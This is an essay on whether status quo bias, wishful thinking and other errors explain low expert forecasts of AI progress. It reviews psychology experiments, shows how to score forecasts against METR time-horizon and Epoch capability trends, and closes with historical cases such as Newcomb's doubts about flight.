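# Status quo bias and wishful thinking in expert forecasts of AI progress

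## What the two biases are and what they would do to a forecast

Researchers, economists, company executives and professional forecasters all predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and by when, and governments and firms plan around these forecasts. Many experts expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, or to stop improving sooner. Two popular explanations for those misses come from psychology. One is status quo bias, meaning that the experts gave too much weight to the world staying as it is. The other is wishful thinking, meaning that they judged fast progress unlikely because they disliked the prospect.

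A wrong forecast alone does not establish either bias. Experts also make wrong forecasts because they lack data, because the question is unclear, or because they follow a rule that usually works. The laboratory evidence for both biases, especially for wishful thinking, is narrower than everyday talk about them suggests.

People use the word "optimistic" for opposite forecasts. It can mean slow progress to someone who fears losing her job to a machine, and fast progress to someone who has put his savings into an AI company. It is clearer to call a forecast slow if it puts progress below what the trend data of the time implied, and fast if it puts progress above that. People usually suspect wishful thinking in slow forecasts that reassure, but enthusiasts can fool themselves just as easily, so any test applied to slow forecasts has to be applied to fast ones too.

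### Status quo bias

In choices, status quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) first demonstrated this bias experimentally, using questionnaires answered by 486 unpaid students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose one of four investments: shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Other students read a version in which a large part of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and the taxes and brokers' fees for switching were insignificant, so they had no financial reason to leave the money where it was.

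With no investment already in place, 32% chose municipal bonds. When the great-uncle's money was already in those bonds, 47% chose them, and when it was in something else, only 21% did. The groups were small (the 47% comes from 19 students), and not every option showed such a clear pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore pooled the answers to several such questions and fitted a simple rule. If a share *n* of people picks an option when nothing is in place, then about 0.17 + 0.83*n* pick it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* pick it when something else is. If two options would otherwise split people evenly, making one the status quo changes the split to roughly 59 to 41 in its favor.

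The finding has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two American online samples of 311 and 316 people, retested four of the original questions and found strong support for the bias in three, including the investment question. The effect did not replicate in the fourth, which was about the colour of a car.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser looked at the health plans of Harvard employees. Only about 3% switched plans in a year, but people may stay with a plan simply because they like it. The study therefore compared them with new employees, who had no existing plan to keep. Among those aged 32 to 41, 12.4% of recent joiners chose the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, against 33.0% of colleagues who had enrolled before 1980. The other age groups showed the same gap. Showing that a forecast close to the present is biased likewise requires evidence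 of what the forecaster would have said without the influence of the status quo.

All of this concerns choices, and nobody in these experiments had to predict how the world would change. Applying status quo bias to forecasts extends the idea to mean putting too much weight on things staying as they are. Some of the causes that Samuelson and Zeckhauser discuss do not apply to forecasts. Switching a health plan takes effort, and people weigh the losses from a switch more heavily than the gains, but a forecaster gives up nothing by writing down a different future.

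Anchoring carries over better to forecasts. A person who anchors starts from an existing number and adjusts it too little. One question asked the students to act as a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a drought. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, the students gave it 153,000 on average. When he had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000, so their figure rose with the old one but by much less. Samuelson and Zeckhauser spend only one sentence on the possibility that such anchoring might also apply to probabilistic forecasts. The wish to be consistent could also carry over. People tend to dismiss information that a past decision of theirs was mistaken, so an expert who has published a forecast of slow progress might dismiss evidence against it.

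### Wishful thinking and motivated reasoning

Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Psychologists also call it desirability bias and treat it as a form of motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two motives that can steer a person's thinking. People who want to be accurate use the methods they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it. Kunda argued that people can believe what they like only as far as they can build a justification that seems reasonable. An expert who would prefer AI to slow down therefore needs an argument that it will, perhaps about training data or the cost of chips. The bias would lie in how readily she accepts that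 argument and how hard she looks for counterarguments.

*Wishful Thinking* (Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, 2011) found a similar effect in how people judge research. Its subjects expected to become parents, and they evaluated purported scientific evidence on whether home care is better for children than day care. Belief and desire can conflict on this question, since a person may believe that home care is better but plan to use day care, and so want the belief to be false. The subjects judged the evidence more by what they wanted to be true than by what they had initially believed. An experiment on election forecasts gave a similar result. People shown a new poll revised their prediction more when the poll favoured the outcome they wanted, and their earlier belief about who would win made no such difference.

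Unlike most beliefs, forecasts will eventually be proved right or wrong by events. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that this should restrain wishful thinking. People do not like to look foolish or to raise their own hopes only to lose them. The restraint should weaken as the forecast date gets further away, since someone making a forecast about 2060 may not live to see whether it was right.

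Krizan and Windschitl's review is the best guide to how strong the effect is, and it gives reasons for caution. It begins with a link between preference and expectation that can arise without wishful thinking. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Similar links appear in later elections and among football fans. What a voter knows about a candidate may shape both her preference and her expectation, or she may come to prefer the candidate she expects to win. To show that wishing for an outcome makes people expect it, a researcher has to vary the wish and hold everything else constant.

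Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 research reports that did so. Most used games of chance. In the classic design, a person sees a pack of cards with a known proportion of marked cards and learns that drawing a marked card will win or lose a point. When researchers asked for an outright prediction of whether the card would be marked, the odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when the person wanted it as when the person did not, across 12 samples of adults. When researchers asked instead how likely a marked card was, or how confident the person felt, wanting the outcome made almost no difference, an average of 0.01 standard deviations over nine samples. Paying people for accuracy or telling them to be accurate made no clear difference to either result, although there were few studies to compare.

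The form of the question may matter so much for two reasons. One is that people who must name a single outcome, with no good basis for choosing, will guess, and their guess will lean toward the outcome they want. Five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) supported this "biased-guessing" account. The other is that a player who can see that half the pack is marked can work out the probability directly, which leaves little room for a wish to affect the answer. Nobody can work out the probability of human-level AI that way, so the null result does not transfer cleanly to AI forecasts given as percentages.

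The evidence from more realistic tasks, which better resemble forecasting AI progress, is thin and mixed. In five experiments on competitions and similar events, wanting an outcome raised people's judgments of its likelihood by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The results varied widely. In two of the experiments, people who had just joined a team for a darts contest rated its players' chances a few percentage points higher than the other team did. In another, people who would win money if their teammate won a trivia contest were too hopeful about easy categories and too gloomy about hard ones, but showed no overall bias.

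A 1999 experiment by William Klein is the most suggestive for expert forecasts. Participants stood to win $15 if a particular one of two contestants did better at estimating numbers of dots. Participants who had seen the result of a single round before judging the contest showed bias, while those who had no information did not. Their wishes seem to have affected their judgment only when they had some evidence to interpret. If that is true in general, knowing a subject well doesn't protect against wishful thinking, because an expert has far more evidence to interpret than a layman.

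In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed American football fans' predictions through a whole National Football League season. The fans were rewarded for accuracy and received plenty of feedback, but their predictions about their favourite teams were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. The researchers argue that experience helps fans tell strong teams from weak ones but also gives them reasons to back their favourite. By comparing different preferences and match-ups, they concluded that desire was causing the error.

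In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) tested whether fans who predict a win for their own team believe it or are only cheering. They asked fans to predict the winner of one game and offered either $5 or $50 for a correct prediction. About half the participants predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted a game between two teams they were neutral about. Even with $50 at stake, partisans picked their favourite far more often than neutral participants picked that same team. The bias was also strong among people whose later answers suggested that they believed their predictions.

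That is good evidence of sincere wishful thinking, but no researcher assigned these fans their teams, and a fan knows more about his own side than a neutral does. Professional distance may not help much. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes research in which fans' expected wins for their own teams added up to more than 300 games, which is arithmetically impossible, and in which reporters for the sports network ESPN were also too hopeful. By Krizan and Windschitl's standard, however, expectations that exceed the facts show only overoptimism, which can come from a wish or from looking closely at one team and barely at its opponents.

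### Errors that need no wish

Some mistakes lower forecasts of technology even when the forecaster does not care about the answer. The best known is exponential growth bias, in which people underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor because they extend it in something closer to a straight line. Many measures of computing have grown by roughly constant factors for long periods, so this bias is a serious alternative to status quo bias and wishful thinking as an explanation for low forecasts.

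In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people the first values of a series that multiplied by about 2.7 each year and asked for the value in the tenth year. The correct answer is *e* to the power of ten, or about 22,000. Nine in ten participants gave less than half that value. Their answers fitted a simple model, which Wagenaar and Timmers restate in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). In this model, people apply a constant growth factor, but one that is much too small. If the true series grows as *e* to the power *bx*, they behave as if *b* were only a fraction of its true value, typically less than a fifth. With a true factor of 2.7 a year, a fifth of the exponent gives a factor of about 1.2, so people would expect not quite threefold growth over five years when the quantity actually grows 148-fold.

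In that paper, more data did not correct people's misperception of exponential growth. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when the same kind of process was shown as a falling series, although even then only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers met the statistical norm.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that later scientists cited too trustingly, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. But there is other evidence for the bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, but underestimated exponential curves. A logarithmic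 scale, which turns constant-factor growth into a straight line, reduced the error.

Missing information is often a better explanation for a wrong forecast than bias. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of people who underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. Similarly, an AI researcher working on one narrow problem may know little about how fast spending on computing is rising, and an outsider may not know what unreleased systems can already do. Their forecasts can be wrong without being biased, and they may correct them as soon as they get the missing information.

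Vague questions cause a different problem. Suppose a survey asks when machines will "understand language". One respondent takes this to mean answering exam questions, and another takes it to mean grasping what a friend leaves unsaid. They may give dates forty years apart while agreeing about every fact. If a judge later declares the first respondent right and the second wrong, the verdict mostly reflects which meaning the judge picked.

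Expecting most things to stay the same is a good rule. Next year's government, borders and bestselling car will mostly be the same as this year's, and a forecaster who always predicts this will beat many who look for dramatic change. Expecting rapid growth to slow down is also a good rule, because many processes that look exponential turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Samuelson and Zeckhauser admit that it is hard to rule out rational reasons for keeping to the status quo. A forecaster whose rule works nineteen times in twenty will still look biased the one time it fails, particularly if people remember only that time.

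### What each explanation predicts

These explanations often lead to the same slow forecast, so a single forecast can't show which one is right. Their effects differ over many forecasts, or when the forecaster's wishes and the shape of the data vary.

| Explanation | The errors to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | Too little change, whatever the forecaster wants | Forecasts that match or exceed the change the data implied |
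| Wishful thinking | Slow forecasts from people who dread fast progress, fast forecasts from people who want it | The same error among people with opposite wishes |
| Exponential growth bias | Forecasts too low for constant-factor growth, and worse over longer periods | An equal error on straight-line trends, or on a logarithmic scale |
| Missing information | Errors that shrink once the forecaster has the figures | The same error among people who had the figures |
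| A vague question | Answers that move when the wording changes | Stable answers under precise wording |
| A sound rule that things persist | Mostly correct forecasts, with misses when a trend breaks | Misses in most cases of the same kind |

Status quo bias and wishful thinking would both lead an expert who fears AI to forecast slow progress, so we learn little from such a forecast about which bias is at work. We can learn more from experts who want fast progress, because wishful thinking cannot explain a forecast below what the trend implied, and status quo bias cannot explain one above it.

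Forecasts of linear trends can separate status quo bias from exponential growth bias. A forecaster anchored to the present should underestimate any rising trend, even a linear one, whereas a forecaster who only mishandles compounding should predict a linear trend well. Participants in the study by Ciccione and colleagues predicted linear trends well. This suggests that ordinary people looking at a chart have no general bias towards expecting no change, although these participants had no reputations or past forecasts to defend.

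Wishful thinking should also vary in strength. *Priors and desires*, a theoretical paper, models it by treating what a person stands to gain from an event as if it were evidence that the event will happen. A single parameter sets the weight of this false evidence, and a negative value produces pessimism instead. The bias grows when the outcome is more uncertain and when the person has more at stake. Applied to AI, this would mean larger distortions in forecasts of human-level machines decades away than in forecasts of next year's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored), and larger distortions among people whose careers depend on the answer. The card experiments also suggest that flat predictions that AI will or will not do something should show more wishful thinking than probabilities do.

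### Can a charge of motive fit any side?

The chief objection to explanations of this kind is that they are too easy to make. If someone says that experts forecast slow progress because they dread what fast progress would do to their profession, someone else can reply that the people who forecast fast progress sell AI, raise money on its promise, or gain attention by warning about it. This kind of argument can be made to fit either forecast equally well, and forecasts about climate change or nuclear war too, so it doesn't explain why experts made the forecasts they did.

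People who diagnose wishful thinking in forecasts of slow AI progress usually have views about AI too, and those views may bias their diagnosis. The legal scholar Kahan notes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning, even when they think slowly and deliberately, and that we may notice it only in people who disagree with us.

The objection is right about most casual accusations, but not about falsifiable ones. Testing for wishful thinking requires learning what forecasters want from a source other than the forecast, then checking whether their errors run in that direction. It also requires a comparison group with no stake in the outcome, like Simmons and Massey's neutral fans. If the neutral group makes the same error, the motive doesn't explain it. Status quo bias is easier to test in one way, because the test doesn't depend on anyone's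 wishes. It only requires a record of whether forecasts fell short of the change implied by the data available at the time.

Forecasts of AI will rarely allow a test as clean as the card games. A researcher can promise some participants a lottery ticket if a stock market index moves by a set amount in a week, and promise others the same ticket if it does not, as Bar-Hillel and Budescu did in 1995 (they found no bias). But no one can randomly assign experts new careers or fears, so most of the evidence will be correlations between what experts believe and what they want or fear. These correlations raise the same problem as the 1932 voters, because a person who thinks powerful AI is close may join an AI company for that very reason, so that the belief came before the interest. Even a well-documented motive does not show that a forecast is wrong, just as a football fan who always predicts a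 win for his own team is right whenever it wins.

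## How to check a forecast against trend data

Whether a forecast was slow depends on how fast the quantity being forecast was already changing when the forecast was made. The trend baseline extends past data at their measured rate, using only data that existed on the day of the forecast. Comparing the forecast with this baseline shows how far the forecaster departed from the trend and in which direction. Trends do end, and a forecaster may have good reason to expect a change, so the reasons for the departure also need to be examined.

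Extrapolating from trends is a crude method, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to predict human-level AI, notes that it has worked reasonably well in related fields such as computer chips.

### From a forecast to a rate

Many forecasts need rewording before anyone can score them. "AI will go on improving, but more slowly" is compatible with almost any outcome. A testable version specifies a quantity, a date and the organisation whose measurement will be used to score it. Where the original wording allows two fair readings, it is best to score both.

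The next step is to take the data series as it stood on the date of the forecast, without later results or corrections. For example, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A forecast made from the February figures should be judged by those figures.

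The series then needs a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line. For quantities that multiply, such as computing power, that is the logarithmic scale. Percentage scores need a different one, because they cannot pass 100%. The usual choice is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81. These steps are similar in size, although the first adds two percentage points and the second adds ten. The scale stretches again near the top, where a rise from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75.

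A forecast can depend on whether a trend in success rates is extended in percentage points or in logits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finished real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The two gains are nearly the same in percentage points, but in logits the longer tasks improved more, by 1.28 against 1.05. Extending the trend for the shorter tasks in percentage points gives 69% after another seven months, 92% after fourteen and an impossible 115% after twenty-one. Extending it in logits gives 71%, 87% and 95%.

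A straight line through the points gives the rate, and the scatter of the points around the line gives an interval that widens further into the future. The interval assumes that the line stays straight, which is usually the weakest part. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports instead that an S-curve model fits best, but it tests each model on the same data used to fit it. Its preferred model also assumes that progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, so a good fit to past data can't confirm the plateau.

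The forecast contains a rate too. If a quantity stands at *A* today and the forecaster expects *B* after *d* days, she expects it to double every

*T* = *d* / log₂(*B*/*A*) days.

If a quantity starts at *A* and has a measured doubling time *T*, the trend gives a baseline of *A* × 2^(*d*/*T*) after time *d*. It helps to compare the forecast's growth rate with the trend's, as well as their end values, because a small difference in rate grows into a large difference in value over a long period.

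If the rates differ, the reader should ask what specific cause would change the pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives one. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) takes up a sizeable part of spending on computing. Presumably, spending on reinforcement learning could then no longer grow faster than the total. The prediction may be wrong, but others can check it against spending figures, which they couldn't do with a claim like "It can't go on like this."

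### One forecast worked through

The example concerns METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, so it measures the task's difficulty rather than how long the system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The set that METR was using in spring 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them METR paid professionals to attempt the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each AI system on every task several times and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

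ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which *p* equals 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the much shorter *t* at which *p* equals 0.8. For GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, the two were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdo's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. Release dates play no part in the fit, so the exponential growth in METR's chart comes from the measurements and not from the method.

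*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the doubling time for one can be used for the other.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public.

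There are 255 days from 20 April to 31 December. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings, so the median expert expected one doubling every 216 days, or about seven months.

Several measured doubling times were available for comparison. METR (2026) combined old results for the earliest models with new results for later ones and got 196 days for the whole period. About six months earlier, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had given a doubling time of possibly four months for 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025 up to August. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Extrapolating from 1.5 hours at each of these rates gives very different baselines.

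| Period and estimate | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| 2024, Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9 hours |
| 2025 up to August, Greenblatt | 135 days | 5.6 hours |
| 2024, METR | about 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| Recent growth, *METR Time Horizons* | 110 days | 7.5 hours |

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours matches the long trend exactly, but it is little more than half the value the recent trend gives. Both comparisons use only information the experts could have had.

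Past growth in the record 80% time horizon supports the faster rates. The record rose 3.6-fold in 257 days, from 25 minutes in early August 2025 to 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to grow 2.3-fold over the next 255 days. Repeating the earlier 3.6-fold growth would have given 5.4 hours. The 25-minute and 1.5-hour values come from different versions of METR's task set, which weakens the comparison.

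On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, almost nine-tenths of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year had happened in 18 days.

One jump is weak evidence about the rate, because a record always moves in jumps. But it does show a flaw in the baseline. The 1.5 hours was a standing record, and if horizons double every four months, a two-month-old record is about 30% below the trend. Every figure in the last column of the table is therefore probably somewhat low, which makes the experts' forecast look a little better there than it should.

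The latest exact value for the 80% horizon is still 3 hours 6 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next big update, came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably the horizon at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about 5.5 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, a 40-hour week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours. This conversion is rough and combines figures from different sets of tasks, but the 80% horizon would have to be almost twelve times shorter for 3.4 hours to be correct.

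The forecast was very probably too low, but it is harder to say whether bias made it low. Wishful thinking doesn't explain it well, since experts, superforecasters and the public gave nearly the same answer, although the experts and superforecasters were much more hopeful than the public about what AI would do for the country. Adjusting too little from 1.5 hours could have produced the number, but so could sensibly trusting six years of data over one year.

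There was also a possible cause for the faster pace, since AI systems may have been speeding up AI research. The best evidence for this came out too late to fault anyone for missing it in an April forecast. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's own index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check much of this.

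### How the check goes wrong

The table shows how much the result depends on the period chosen. Someone could make the experts look biased by using only the last year, or defend them by going back to 2019. Even for 2024 alone, METR's tentative estimate and Greenblatt's differ by about two months, because only a few models advance the trend in any one year. A fair check reports several periods, or uses the one whose rate would have best predicted the results available before the forecast.

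Benchmarks also become less informative once the best systems solve nearly all the tasks, because differences in score then depend on a few items. On a test of 100 problems, going from 98 to 99 correct is a step of 0.70 in logits, about as large as the step from 2% to 4%, but it depends on a single problem. Similarly, in May 2026 METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its set had too few tasks long enough to tell such systems apart. If a chart flattens in that range, the cause may be a shortage of long tasks rather than slower progress.

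Faulty tasks can also make progress appear to plateau. If 5% of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 95% and seems to have stalled. OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, reject correct solutions, and that models had already seen some of the problems in training. Rejecting correct solutions lowers scores and prior exposure raises them, so a score could be too low or too high.

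Changes in testing methods can also alter a trend. In January 2026, METR replaced its earlier task set with a new one (Time Horizon 1.1). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the results of seven systems on both sets. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose against the old with a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling on the old set therefore became a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months would shrink to under six without any system improving. METR nevertheless found the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, using the old set and using a mixture of old and new results. It did not retest the models from before 2023, so the early part of both trends rests on the same data points.

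Even with the tasks held fixed, equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth of earlier years may come from systems moving through this easier range. That can't explain much of the rise in the 80% record between August 2025 and April 2026, because the record began at 25 minutes and almost all of the rise was above 30 minutes.

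The times humans take on the tasks are uncertain too, but this affects the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the chart with that uncertainty included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If the same error affects the starting and final horizons, it cancels out of the growth rate, but it still distorts a comparison between 3.4 hours on METR's tasks and 3.4 hours of ordinary office work.

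Forecasters can most easily get the answer they want by choosing a data series after seeing the results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or unsolvable requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extending METR's chart would suggest.

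METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and its November update included tasks that require judgment. One was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam's numbers are a good reason to doubt that an AI system with a long time horizon can do a researcher's job. They don't make the LEAP forecast more accurate, because the panel was asked about METR's benchmark. Someone could fairly cite OpenAI's series if they had originally predicted slow progress "in the real world".

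### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses benchmark saturation by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. A single benchmark separates models only within a limited range, since weak models all fail it and strong models all pass. But the ranges overlap, and many models have taken several of the tests, so researchers can estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. An examiner can similarly compare pupils who sat different papers if enough of the papers share some questions. New, harder benchmarks can be added to the index as models approach the maximum score on old ones.

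A drawback of the ECI is that its points have no meaning outside the index, whereas a time horizon is measured in hours. Naam's rule of thumb is that each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points among the models METR measured.

The Rosetta Stone paper tested its index against past data. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. According to the paper, the method doesn't account for what drives the trend, so it would miss a slowdown, or a speed-up caused by AI helping with research.

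Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast of this kind for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The top score was then 154 and had recently grown by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 was 169, which extends the trend by about a year. By the rule of thumb, 15.5 points a year means the 80% time horizon doubles about every four months, so even before the LEAP panel answered, the index's growth matched the faster rates in the table.

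Growth reported since then suggests that her forecast is close. In November the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of the index that OpenAI runs internally. At those rates, the index would rise from 154 to 168 or about 170 in a year. Neither rate is a perfect test of the forecast, because both periods began before it was made and OpenAI's version may not match Epoch's.

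By contrast, when the record 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every five months. A doubling every four months would have given 39 hours, which is closer to METR's figure of a work week. Cotra expected fast progress, but her forecast was still too low where it assumed slower growth than the recent trend, though one pair of forecasts proves little.

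### Checking one's own forecast

Forecasters can check their own forecasts the same way, and the most useful safeguard is to write them down before the results arrive. In December 2024, Cotra recorded her forecasts for 2025. When she scored them, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. People usually suspect the opposite error, underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating practical use. Cotra thought she had made that error in earlier years, but she had no clear record to check.

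A written forecast also makes it harder to excuse a miss. Cotra first thought she had misread the revenue question, which asked for December's revenue times twelve, not the year's total. That total was close to $17 billion. She then realised that she had multiplied the starting value she was given by the growth she expected, so the misreading did not excuse the miss.

Another safeguard is to consider the opposite. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 by asking people with firm views about the death penalty to judge research on whether it deters murder. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced their bias, but telling them to be fair and unbiased did not. A reader who likes Naam's conclusion could ask whether she would have accepted his adjustments to OpenAI's data if they had shown rapid progress. Someone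 alarmed by METR's report on Anthropic could ask what he would have thought of an equally redacted report that found no acceleration.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect status quo bias in ethics. Their main case was the use of technology to raise human intelligence. Suppose someone thinks that raising it would be bad. If they think that lowering it would also be bad, they believe that the present level happens to be about the best one, and they should explain why. They may have a good reason, such as the cost or risk of changing anything. If they don't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

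The test was designed for judgments about what would be good, and only part of it applies to forecasts. A forecaster who expects the doubling time to lengthen from four months to seven can imagine that it had always been two months and ask what she would predict then. If she would predict four, her rule is to expect progress to slow whatever the current trend is, and she needs a reason for that rule. She can also ask whether she would accept an argument for faster progress that was as strong as her argument for slower progress.

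The test is mainly based on the idea that a preference for the present level of something needs defending, because there is no general reason why that level should be the best. But this idea does not apply to forecasts, because expecting little change is often a sound rule.

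## Experts who ruled out flight and atomic energy

Some forecasters say something can't be done at all, so their forecasts contain no rate to compare with a trend. Two such forecasts appear in many collections of bad predictions. In October 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that practical flying machines were out of reach, and the Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the atom, and nine years later a reactor was running in Chicago.

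### Newcomb and the flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901), Newcomb argued from geometry. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. The smallest machine therefore has the best chance of flying. Newcomb predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man, he wrote, would take "some new metal or some new force".

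Newcomb returned to the subject in The Independent on 22 October 1903, two weeks after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, failed its first trial with a man aboard. He later reprinted the essay, with passages from the older one, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He estimated that a flat wing ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet a second, but would stay up only at that speed. "How is he ever going to stop?" he asked (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). He argued that a steamship with a broken engine floats until help arrives, but a flying machine would fall.

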